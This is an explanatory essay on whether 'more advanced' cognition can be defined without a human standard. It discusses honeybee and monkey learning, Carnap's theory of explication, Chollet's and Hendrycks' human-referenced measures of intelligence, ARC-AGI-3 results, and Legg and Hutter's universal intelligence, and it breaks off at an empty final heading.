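# Defining "more advanced" cognition without a human standard, and what classifying capacities does for prediction

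## What "more advanced" could mean

People often describe some minds as more advanced than others, such as a chimpanzee's compared with a frog's, or an adult's compared with an infant's. More recently, they have said the same of computer programs. Scientists make such comparisons mainly in comparative psychology, which studies mental abilities across species, and in artificial intelligence, where researchers compare machines with one another and with people. Neither field has settled what "more advanced" means, or whether it is more than a judgement of how closely a mind resembles a human one.

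The ladder of nature (*scala naturae*) is the old idea that all living things stand on a single scale from lower to higher, with humans near the top. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described evolution as change in response to the environment, with no climb toward better beings. Yet in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he still wrote of "higher" and "lower" animals, and held that the mental gap between humans and the higher animals is a matter of degree. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued against the ladder in 1969, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), most researchers now avoid asking which species is smarter.

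The young honeybee is one case that shows the trouble with the question. When she has just finished her duties inside the hive, she makes a few orientation flights, on which she learns the landmarks, the profile of the horizon and the course of the sun. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught such bees and released them elsewhere. After four to six orientation flights, the bees knew the area within about 500 metres of the hive and flew fast and straight home from the sectors they had explored. Even one flight is enough for a direct return from the sector it covered, according to *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*.

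If a capuchin monkey needed many more outings than the bee to learn a comparable stretch of forest, the bee would be the faster learner, but the monkey has a different advantage. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, waits, and then has to pick the item that is the same as the sample (or, in another version, different from it). *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* points out that honeybees can learn such rules with fewer than a million neurons. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* reports that they manage it only when the wait is short, whereas the length of the wait makes no difference for capuchins. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about which animal is more advanced, with those who prize quick learning choosing the bee and those who prize flexibility choosing the monkey.

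We have to suppose that the monkey is slow, because speed of learning does not depend neatly on the kind of animal. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) plots the number of trials that learners need on various tasks, which spans four orders of magnitude. Rats and mice learn to fear a harmless stimulus after a single pairing with a shock. Learning fast also does not have to make an animal less flexible. Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, trained bees to expect a reward from yellow flowers and then moved the reward to blue ones. The bees that had learned yellow fastest were also quick to switch.

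Giving every subject the same task doesn't show which is more advanced either. *Structuring the World* describes a study in which Avarguès-Weber and colleagues showed the same displays of shapes to honeybees, human adults and infants. The bees applied what they had learned to new displays as successfully as the humans did, but they learned differently. They picked up the frequencies of single shapes first and pairs later, and never showed that they had learned conditional probabilities (for instance, that whenever shape A appears, shape B stands to its left). The humans began with the largest reliable chunks. The neurobiologist Randolf Menzel (2013) calls it practically impossible to compare the cognitive capacities of animals from different environments, because adequate measures are lacking. He adds that these capacities obviously differ, which is consistent with his first claim because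 capacities can differ without one being more advanced.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up performance, which is what a system does on one occasion, and capacity, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. A bee that gets lost when released in country she hasn't explored performs badly, but she can still learn routes. In the better-known mirror test, an experimenter puts an odourless mark on an anaesthetised animal's forehead and later watches whether the animal investigates it in front of a mirror. Dogs fail this test, but they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as evidence of some self-recognition by smell. Their failure at the mirror is therefore rather weak evidence that they lack the capacity to recognise themselves.

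That definition depends on what counts as "suitable conditions." Nichola Raihani's *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* describes bumblebees that had learned to push a ball off an artificial flower to get at sugar. When experimenters moved the flower to the ceiling, most of the bees rolled the ball underneath and climbed up. Bees that had not been trained to push the ball never solved the problem. One could say that they lacked the capacity, or that they had it and lacked suitable conditions, so a claim about capacity needs to specify the conditions.

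The quarrel over the bee and the monkey raises two questions. The first is whether "more advanced" means anything that does not depend on resemblance to humans, and the second is what anyone gains by sorting minds according to their capacities. Sorting could be useful even if "more advanced" had no independent meaning. Doctors use blood groups to predict which transfusions are safe, and nobody thinks group O is more advanced than group A. Similarly, a biologist who knows that an animal can match samples only over short delays might expect it to struggle with other tasks that involve a long wait, without needing to decide whether the animal is higher or lower. Conversely, a ranking of animals by number of neurons does not depend on resemblance to humans, but it might still predict very little.

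### Carnap on vague concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1968), in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of a chapter he first published in 1950, distinguished three types of scientific concept. A classificatory concept, such as "warm" or "metal", sorts things into a few mutually exclusive groups. A comparative concept, such as "warmer than", orders things without giving them numbers. A quantitative concept, such as temperature, assigns numbers. Carnap thought that psychologists and social scientists who can't find a quantitative concept too often settle for classificatory ones and overlook comparative ones.

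"More advanced than" is a comparative concept, and this already imposes some logic on it. Nothing is more advanced than itself; if A is more advanced than B, then B is not more advanced than A; and if A is more advanced than B and B than C, then A is more advanced than C. Carnap preferred to start from the weaker relation "at least as advanced as", because it allows one to define the others:

- A and B are equally advanced if each is at least as advanced as the other.
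- A is more advanced than B if A is at least as advanced as B, and B is not at least as advanced as A.

If neither the bee nor the monkey is more advanced than the other, they may be equally advanced, or the comparison may have no answer. The relation "more advanced than" is not enough by itself to distinguish these cases. Carnap allowed for comparisons without an answer. One may know how to compare the achievements of two people in the same field, he noted, but have no idea how to compare a physicist with a historian. It is easier to test whether one person knows physics better than another. Likewise, "The bee learns routes faster than the monkey" is easier to test than "The bee is more advanced than the monkey" because it names the ability being compared.

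Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". Because the old concept is inexact, he argued, it makes little sense to ask whether the new one is correct. We can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. He set four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that we can use it to state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

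Carnap's example is "fish". The word used to mean roughly "animal that lives in water", and people who called whales fish were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. They could have defined an equally exact concept that included whales. They gave up similarity to the old concept for fruitfulness, because animals that share gills and cold blood have far more other properties in common than animals that share a habitat. Facts motivated the change, but it was a change in language. Brun (2015) remarks in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the everyday concept is still perfectly good for fishmongers.

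*Piscis* also illustrates what philosophers call a projectible category, one whose observed members are a reliable guide to its unobserved members. An anatomist who has dissected a hundred fish in the zoologist's sense can predict much more about the next fish than she could predict about the next sea creature after dissecting a hundred assorted ones. Natural kinds are categories that match structure in the world well enough to support explanation and prediction, and theories of natural kinds try to explain why some categories are projectible and others are not.

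Temperature is the more instructive example for ranking minds, because people first judged "warmer" by how things felt on their skin. Carnap imagines entering a moderately heated room twice, once from an overheated room and once from the cold. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer reads the same, and people now trust the thermometer. So a comparison can begin with human reactions and lead to a concept that is defined without them and can even be used to correct them. This gives some hope that "more advanced" could also be freed from its human origins. But temperature gained its authority by appearing in many important laws, and Carnap warned that exactness alone does not bring this about. He observed that psychologists have sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it when they failed to find the laws they expected.

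The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so little is lost by giving up the original wording. Strawson's objection has some force for minds. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's tests to rival definitions of intelligence, including a deliberately silly one that defines intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what anyone meant by intelligence. A measure of "advanced" that ranked moths above monkeys would face the same objection, unless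 it yielded enough laws to make up for being so unlike the everyday concept.

### How humans enter a definition

Critics often call a standard for minds "human-centred" without saying how it depends on humans. A standard can depend on humans through its meaning, its choice of tasks, the calibration of its scale, or the interests that make the comparison worth making.

If "more advanced" is defined by reference to humans, it means "closer to the human case". Few scientists would say this outright, but some of their language implies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes Starzak and Gray's complaint that the field keeps asking whether animals have "complex human-like cognitive abilities" or something simpler. The phrase implies that complexity and likeness to humans always go together. The same idea affects how researchers interpret studies of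 copying. Young children readily imitate even the steps of a demonstration that do nothing to produce the result, while great apes mostly leave those steps out. Researchers have described this as a failure by the apes, though one could equally say that the apes found the more efficient solution.

The choice of tasks can favour humans even when the definition never mentions them. The criterion "able to recognise itself" can be applied to any creature, but the usual test relies on a mirror, and sight is the sense that people value most. Gorillas may do badly on this test because they treat eye contact as a threat. During the twentieth century, researchers also put great effort into teaching apes forms of language, evidently because humans prize language. This kind of bias distorts the evidence about a capacity but doesn't change the concept, so better tests can correct it.

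Calibration concerns the units of a scale. The Celsius scale takes its fixed points from the freezing and boiling of water, though heat is not specific to water. IQ scores similarly place a test-taker relative to the distribution of human scores. Chen points out that a machine's rise from 50 to 55 might be a large improvement that looks trivial on a scale built for people. Rescaling a single test this way doesn't change the order of the test-takers, but when several tests are combined, the spread of human scores can determine which machine ranks higher. Suppose machine X beats machine Y by ten points on vocabulary, and Y beats X by five points on memory. X leads on total raw points. But if the standard deviation of human scores is ten points on vocabulary and two on memory, X is one standard deviation ahead on vocabulary and two and a half behind on memory, so Y ranks higher overall.

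Interests are the most harmless of the four. People study earthquakes largely because earthquakes kill people, but an earthquake's magnitude is a fact about the ground. (The Mercalli scale does depend on humans, since it grades earthquakes partly by what people feel and what happens to their buildings.) The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees* quotes the neuroethologist Andrew Barron, who said that the bees in his team's study learned and abstracted rhythms faster than the best AI of the time, and that they might give computer scientists new ideas. The interest here is in engineering, but speed of learning can be defined without mentioning people.

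A view can reject one of these and keep another. Chen wants a non-anthropocentric definition, one that doesn't use human abilities as its meaning or its scale. But the purpose is still to compare humans with machines, and Chen wants "more intelligent" to keep the sense it has when one person says it of another. Someone else might hold that "advanced" just means "human-like" and still take care to test dogs by smell. "More advanced" depends on humans by definition only when humans are part of its meaning, though calibration can bring the dependence back once several scores are combined into one ranking.

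### Five positions

Some hold that humans are the only workable standard for a general comparison of minds. Others, mostly theorists of machine intelligence, think a formal mathematical measure can replace the human standard. A third group judges how advanced a mind is by its computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, representations, memory and routes of information flow from which its processes are built. Many comparative psychologists hold that minds differ without being higher or lower. Some philosophers of science think a classification of minds should be judged by what it predicts, whether or not it ranks them.

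## The view that humans are the only workable standard

Comparing two minds requires choosing tasks to compare them on, and the case for a human standard starts from that choice. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made this case at length in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted a way to measure progress toward machines with human-like general intelligence, and he concluded that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

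### Why intelligence needs a scope

Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about optimisation. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other, so a method can succeed only by suiting the problems it is used on. The theorem proves little about minds on its own, since the problems that arise in our universe are a small and orderly part of all possible problems. Human intelligence could still be universal in the sense that matters, able to handle any task that could arise in our universe.

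Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested many people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would be correlated, and we could sum up the pattern as general fitness. But even a very fit person can't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies are adaptable only within a narrow range of environments, and Chollet holds that the same is true of human minds. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Given a few dots on a page, they quickly find a nearly shortest route through all of them. But when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules, repeatedly picking the farthest dot.

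Chollet argues that a mind is intelligent over some scope of tasks, and that "general intelligence" without a scope is not a sensible goal. He adds that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at this time. These claims are meant to show that the human frame is necessary. He disagrees with, among others, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed to measure all agents on a single absolute scale.

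### Chollet's definition

Chollet doesn't measure intelligence by skill, because a developer can increase a program's skill at a task just by giving it more data. For example, a program could store a table of situations in a video game, each with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could play almost any game well, but it would be useless at the next game until someone filled another table. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

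He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in the scope. The other terms are as follows:

- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that whoever makes the comparison places on solving it.
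- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses credit.
- $P$ stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system already contains before training.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training. Repetition adds nothing once the learner has absorbed the lesson.
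- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty. It is the share of a solution that one could not derive from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Chollet measures all these shares by the length of computer programs. The information in a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the contribution of the system's prior knowledge is how much that knowledge shortens the program. No general procedure can calculate these lengths exactly, so researchers have to approximate them.

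Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one would get the new point right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the earlier points mislabels a later one.

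Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task. Both began with a fifth of the solution ($P = 0.2$), and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for each. The fast learner needed experience worth 0.3 and the slow one 0.8. The fast learner's ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the slow learner's is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, so on this task the fast learner is twice as intelligent.

The same calculation complicates the case of the young honeybee, who learns the area around her hive in a few flights. Her experience is small, which raises her score. But if much of her navigational ability is innate, her priors are large, which lowers it. A monkey that needed more outings might still score higher if it started with less prior knowledge. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start from similar priors, share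 a scope and can all reach the same level of skill, and few pairs of species meet those conditions.

The formula itself doesn't refer to humans. A human standard enters when someone chooses the scope and the values $\omega_T$. Chollet says that to evaluate human-like intelligence, we would give tasks irrelevant to human life a value of zero. A biologist could use the tasks of a foraging insect instead, and the formula would work just as well.

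### The standard in use

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tie their definition more closely to humans. In *A Definition of AGI*, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. They took ten broad abilities from it, weighted each at 10%, and scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

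| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

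These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, although AI companies had released many stronger ones.

The individual rows are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it met yesterday. A person with that combination would have a neurological disorder. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% overall and still be crippled by amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also say equal weights are only one reasonable choice.

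This human standard is demanding, since a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. Few adults are likely to meet it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human performance "anthropofabulation", and a standard that nobody has met in testing is open to that charge.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed using measured human performance instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. For each faculty, researchers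 would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same wide range of unpublished tasks, under the same conditions and with the same instructions and tools. The system's score on a faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for making humans the reference. Psychology and neuroscience have studied human cognition for decades, which provides tested theory to draw on. A machine with all the cognitive capacities of humans would also be a historic and philosophical milestone and have many applications. They want a demographically representative sample of people, to capture the range of human ability. However, they restrict it to adults with at least an upper secondary education, because people will use these systems in situations that call for abilities developed through schooling. These reasons do not imply that humans are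 the only possible standard. They call their taxonomy a starting point and expect that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), instead compares systems with skilled humans. A "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th, and a superintelligence beats them all. The choice of group makes a large difference. A program that translates Finnish better than 99% of adults with a secondary education may only have beaten people who don't know Finnish, and it could still be worse than most translators. There are therefore many possible human standards, and anyone who adopts one has to specify which humans it uses.

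### What human tests predict

The human standard also has a track record. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first intelligence test in the early twentieth century to distinguish children with mental disabilities from children with behaviour problems. Psychologists have since judged such tests largely by whether they predict things people care about, such as success at school. Chollet takes this as further support for his view, arguing that a measure of intelligence can be "valid" only relative to human values.

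Job performance is the best-known example. For many years psychologists put the correlation between tests of general cognitive ability and performance at work at about 0.51. Employers tend to hire high scorers, so the correlation is lower among people who already have the job than among all applicants, and researchers adjust their figures upward. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analyses had adjusted too much, and they lowered the estimate to 0.31. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the higher scorer would be the better worker in about 60 of 100 random pairs of applicants, compared with about 67 under the old estimate. The tests are still useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but they are a weak guide to how any one applicant will perform.

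The record is about people, though, and doesn't automatically apply to other systems. A test score predicts how well someone will learn a job partly because people acquire their test skills in similar ways. Chollet remarks that no one is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, such programs display the programmer's intelligence, and ANALOGY's score was no evidence that it could learn a clerk's job. A language model trained on questions very like those in the test raises the same problem in a less obvious form.

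A test designed for humans might also predict what machines or animals will do, but researchers would have to check that it does. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how their ten faculties relate to real-world performance. The equivalent study in animals would test whether individuals that score well also do better at something that matters in their lives.

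### Minds that don't fit on the scale

A human scale may be unable to rank minds that exceed humans or differ from them. A percentile of human performance has a ceiling, so two systems that outperform everyone in the sample get the same score, however far apart they are. Hendrycks's total stops at 100% for the same reason.

This problem has now arisen in practice. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games built to test his idea of intelligence. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and it measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes to finish a level. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that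 by September the model had scored as high as 99.9%. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The foundation had tested roughly 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median among those who finished that level. The median that Astra beat therefore excludes the people who got stuck. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all of the games means that some people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of twelve players completed every level of the game sp80.

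A defender of the human standard can reply that this scale worked well for a system above the human level, because an action count has no ceiling at the human median. If another system finished the same levels with a third of the human number of actions, it would rank above Astra. But the human count is now just a convenient reference mark, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, and removing it wouldn't change the order of the systems on any given level. The reply therefore defends the scale, but it also shows that the ranking needed humans only to choose the games.

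Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. The foundation counts actions and ignores the computing done between them. It reports that one nearly perfect Astra run cost $17,332, while the energy a player's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents at electricity prices. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a price for computing and the second covers energy alone. Still, someone who cared most about energy would have no reason to call Astra the more efficient learner. The set-up also affected Astra's score, which was 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved from one request to the next and at best 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it wrote for itself.

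Minds whose capacities differ from ours are harder to place on a human scale than minds that surpass us at the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems perceive by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. No human can do this, so there is no human percentile for it. They hope that later versions of the taxonomy will cover such capacities, but adding lidar to the taxonomy would not supply a human baseline. A honeybee, a frog and an octopus would all score zero on reading, writing and calculus, so the scale would distinguish them from well-educated adults but hardly from one another.

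The best reply is to make the smaller claim that a human scale suits some questions. Chollet says that he is measuring a human-like form of intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to know how far machines are from matching an educated adult. Both aims are reasonable, and a human scale suits them, though it doesn't guarantee agreement. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there" when asked whether AGI has arrived with Astra. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had all but completed, declined to call it AGI. But the smaller claim gives up on the general question of what makes cognition more advanced, because a human scale can rank the bee and the monkey only by how much each resembles a person.

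### Whose limits?

The other objection is that "necessary" doesn't follow from "the only scope we can assess". What we can assess depends on our instruments, patience and imagination. If astronomers could see only the nearer stars, it wouldn't follow that a star has to be near the Earth.

Chollet largely accepts this. He says that forms of intelligence very different from ours could exist and could have value, and his phrase "at this time" leaves open that the limits could change. He also gives evidence that people judge intelligence badly. We are quick to see it in language and tool use, he writes, and slow to see it in an octopus's camouflage, which is complex and highly adaptable but unlike anything we do. If our sense of what counts as intelligence is this narrow, that looks like a reason to correct it, much as people came to trust thermometers over their skin.

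We can also assess tasks that aren't relevant to humans. The homing experiments with young honeybees, for example, tested whether they could find their way back to a hive. Humans don't need to do this, and the criterion of success comes from what bees need to do. Such tasks could serve as the scope in Chollet's own formula.

His defenders could answer that this works for one ability at a time, but that a general comparison has to weigh homing against matching samples or learning rhythms. People have to choose those weights, they could say, so the human frame returns through $\omega_T$. This is the most persuasive version of the view, and it is right that somebody must choose the weights. But the weights humans choose need not favour minds that resemble humans. An engineer designing a tiny drone might value quick learning of routes by a very small brain most, and on her weights the honeybee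 would rank above both the monkey and humans. Chollet's argument shows that a general comparison needs a scope and a set of values, but it makes humans the standard only if we add the premise that what we value is being like us.

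## The view that a formal measure can replace the human standard

Anyone who compares minds across many tasks has to decide which tasks count and how much weight to give each one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to make that decision without relying on human judgment. Their measure covers every task that a computer could simulate and weights each task by one of its mathematical properties. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots.

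Legg and Hutter started from human opinion. They surveyed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and summed up intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

### How the measure works

An agent is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. Legg and Hutter compare this to training a dog, where trainers reward the behaviour they want because they can't explain the task.

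In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns 0.1. (The total reward in any environment may not exceed 1.) With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" can expect a total of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses "two" can expect 0.25. This expected total is the agent's value in the environment, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for agent $\pi$ and environment $\mu$. If both coins are two-headed, always guessing "one" earns nothing, while an agent that switches to "two" after two misses earns 0.8, so an agent has to learn to do well in both games.

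The values then need weights, which can't all be equal because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, an answer that would get no credit. Agents that expect simple patterns will likewise tend to score higher if simple environments carry more weight.

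To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something, as Chollet later did. Its name is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity, because hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, just as each extra coin toss halves the probability of getting one particular sequence of heads and tails. To find an agent's universal intelligence, one multiplies its value in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results:

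$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a low score, because chess is only one environment, and not a very simple one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would get the highest score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because both depend on $K$, which researchers can only approximate. Legg and Hutter offered $\Upsilon$ as a definition and left the tests for later.

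Only behaviour affects the score. A gigantic table of stored responses that did well in enough environments would be highly intelligent by this definition, though it would score lower under Chollet's formula because of its built-in knowledge. Using fewer resources doesn't raise the score either. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

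Legg and Hutter describe the measure as objective and "in no way anthropocentric" because it rests on the concept of computation. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so computability doesn't look like the product of one culture or species. The definition involves no human judges or scores, and Legg and Hutter allow that people might not rank especially high, because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses. The sum covers every computable task with every computable way of rewarding it, so nobody has to choose the tasks or the rewards, only the weights.

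### A ranking that reverses

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A calculation that takes one line in a language designed for statistics might take a page in a language designed for drawing. In Legg and Hutter's definition, a reference machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, serves as the language. There are infinitely many such machines, and the length assigned to an environment can depend on which one is used.

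Suppose there are only three environments. On one reference machine their descriptions take 2, 4 and 6 bits, and on another they take 6, 4 and 2. Agent A is very good in the first environment and poor in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the first and very good in the others.

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
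| Second | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1/64 (6 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A's score | 0.241 | 0.077 | | |
| B's score | 0.170 | 0.288 | | |

A leads on the first machine by 0.241 to 0.170, and B leads on the second by 0.288 to 0.077, although neither agent has changed. A ranking could therefore depend on the machine. But this toy calculation uses three environments instead of infinitely many, with lengths picked to make the reversal easy to see, so it can't establish how serious the problem is for the real measure.

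### How far the machine matters

The invariance theorem seems to reduce the problem of choosing a reference machine. Any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to an object's complexity. That length is the same for every object. For large objects, this makes the choice of machine almost irrelevant. If the shortest description of a file takes a million bits, a translator of 1,000 bits adds at most 0.1%.

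But the intelligence measure uses $2^{-K}$, so adding a constant to the length multiplies the weight by a factor. A translator of only 10 bits could shrink a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy example, a change of four bits, or a factor of 16, was enough to reverse the ranking. Short programs carry most of the weight, and a fixed number of bits makes the greatest relative difference to their length.

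Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution, and this admission is hard to reconcile with calling the measure objective.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how badly an unlucky choice of machine could turn out. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs that environment. Programs that begin with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 do nothing, and the programs of an ordinary machine work only with eleven zeros in front of them. This machine can compute everything that any other machine can, but chess has a weight of one half,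 and all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth. An agent's universal intelligence is therefore half its value at chess, give or take 0.001, which puts Deep Blue close to the top of the scale.

Hutter himself later co-wrote the paper with the most damaging results, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which contrasts acting with predicting. An ideal predictor that favours simple hypotheses makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and switching machines changes that limit only by a constant. The predictor can correct its errors because it sees what came next whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent's starting assumptions keep it from trying something, it may never learn that those assumptions were wrong.

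They exploited this by constructing a "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to possible environments before it has any evidence. The dogmatic prior gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from a prescribed behaviour leads to zero reward for ever. An AIXI that starts from this prior will stick to the prescribed behaviour unless it already expects almost no reward from it, so it never learns that departing would not end its rewards. If the prescribed behaviour is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that always does nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

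"Subjective" here means relative to a reference machine, not to humans. A ranking that puts Deep Blue or a do-nothing agent on top is hardly biased towards people. The results therefore refute the claim that the measure is objective, but not the claim that its definition doesn't refer to humans. They show that the mathematics doesn't determine which reference machine to use, so somebody has to choose one.

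We cannot avoid the choice by doing without weights. We could then call one agent more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Leike and Hutter proved that this criterion produces no ranking at all. Any two agents that behave differently take different actions in the same situation at some point. One environment gives the maximum reward for ever after the first agent's action and none after the second's, and another environment does the opposite. Even AIXI therefore does not rank above an agent that does nothing. When the set of tasks includes everything computable, the ordering comes entirely from the weights, which supports Chollet's rejection of absolute scales.

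### Whether natural machines agree

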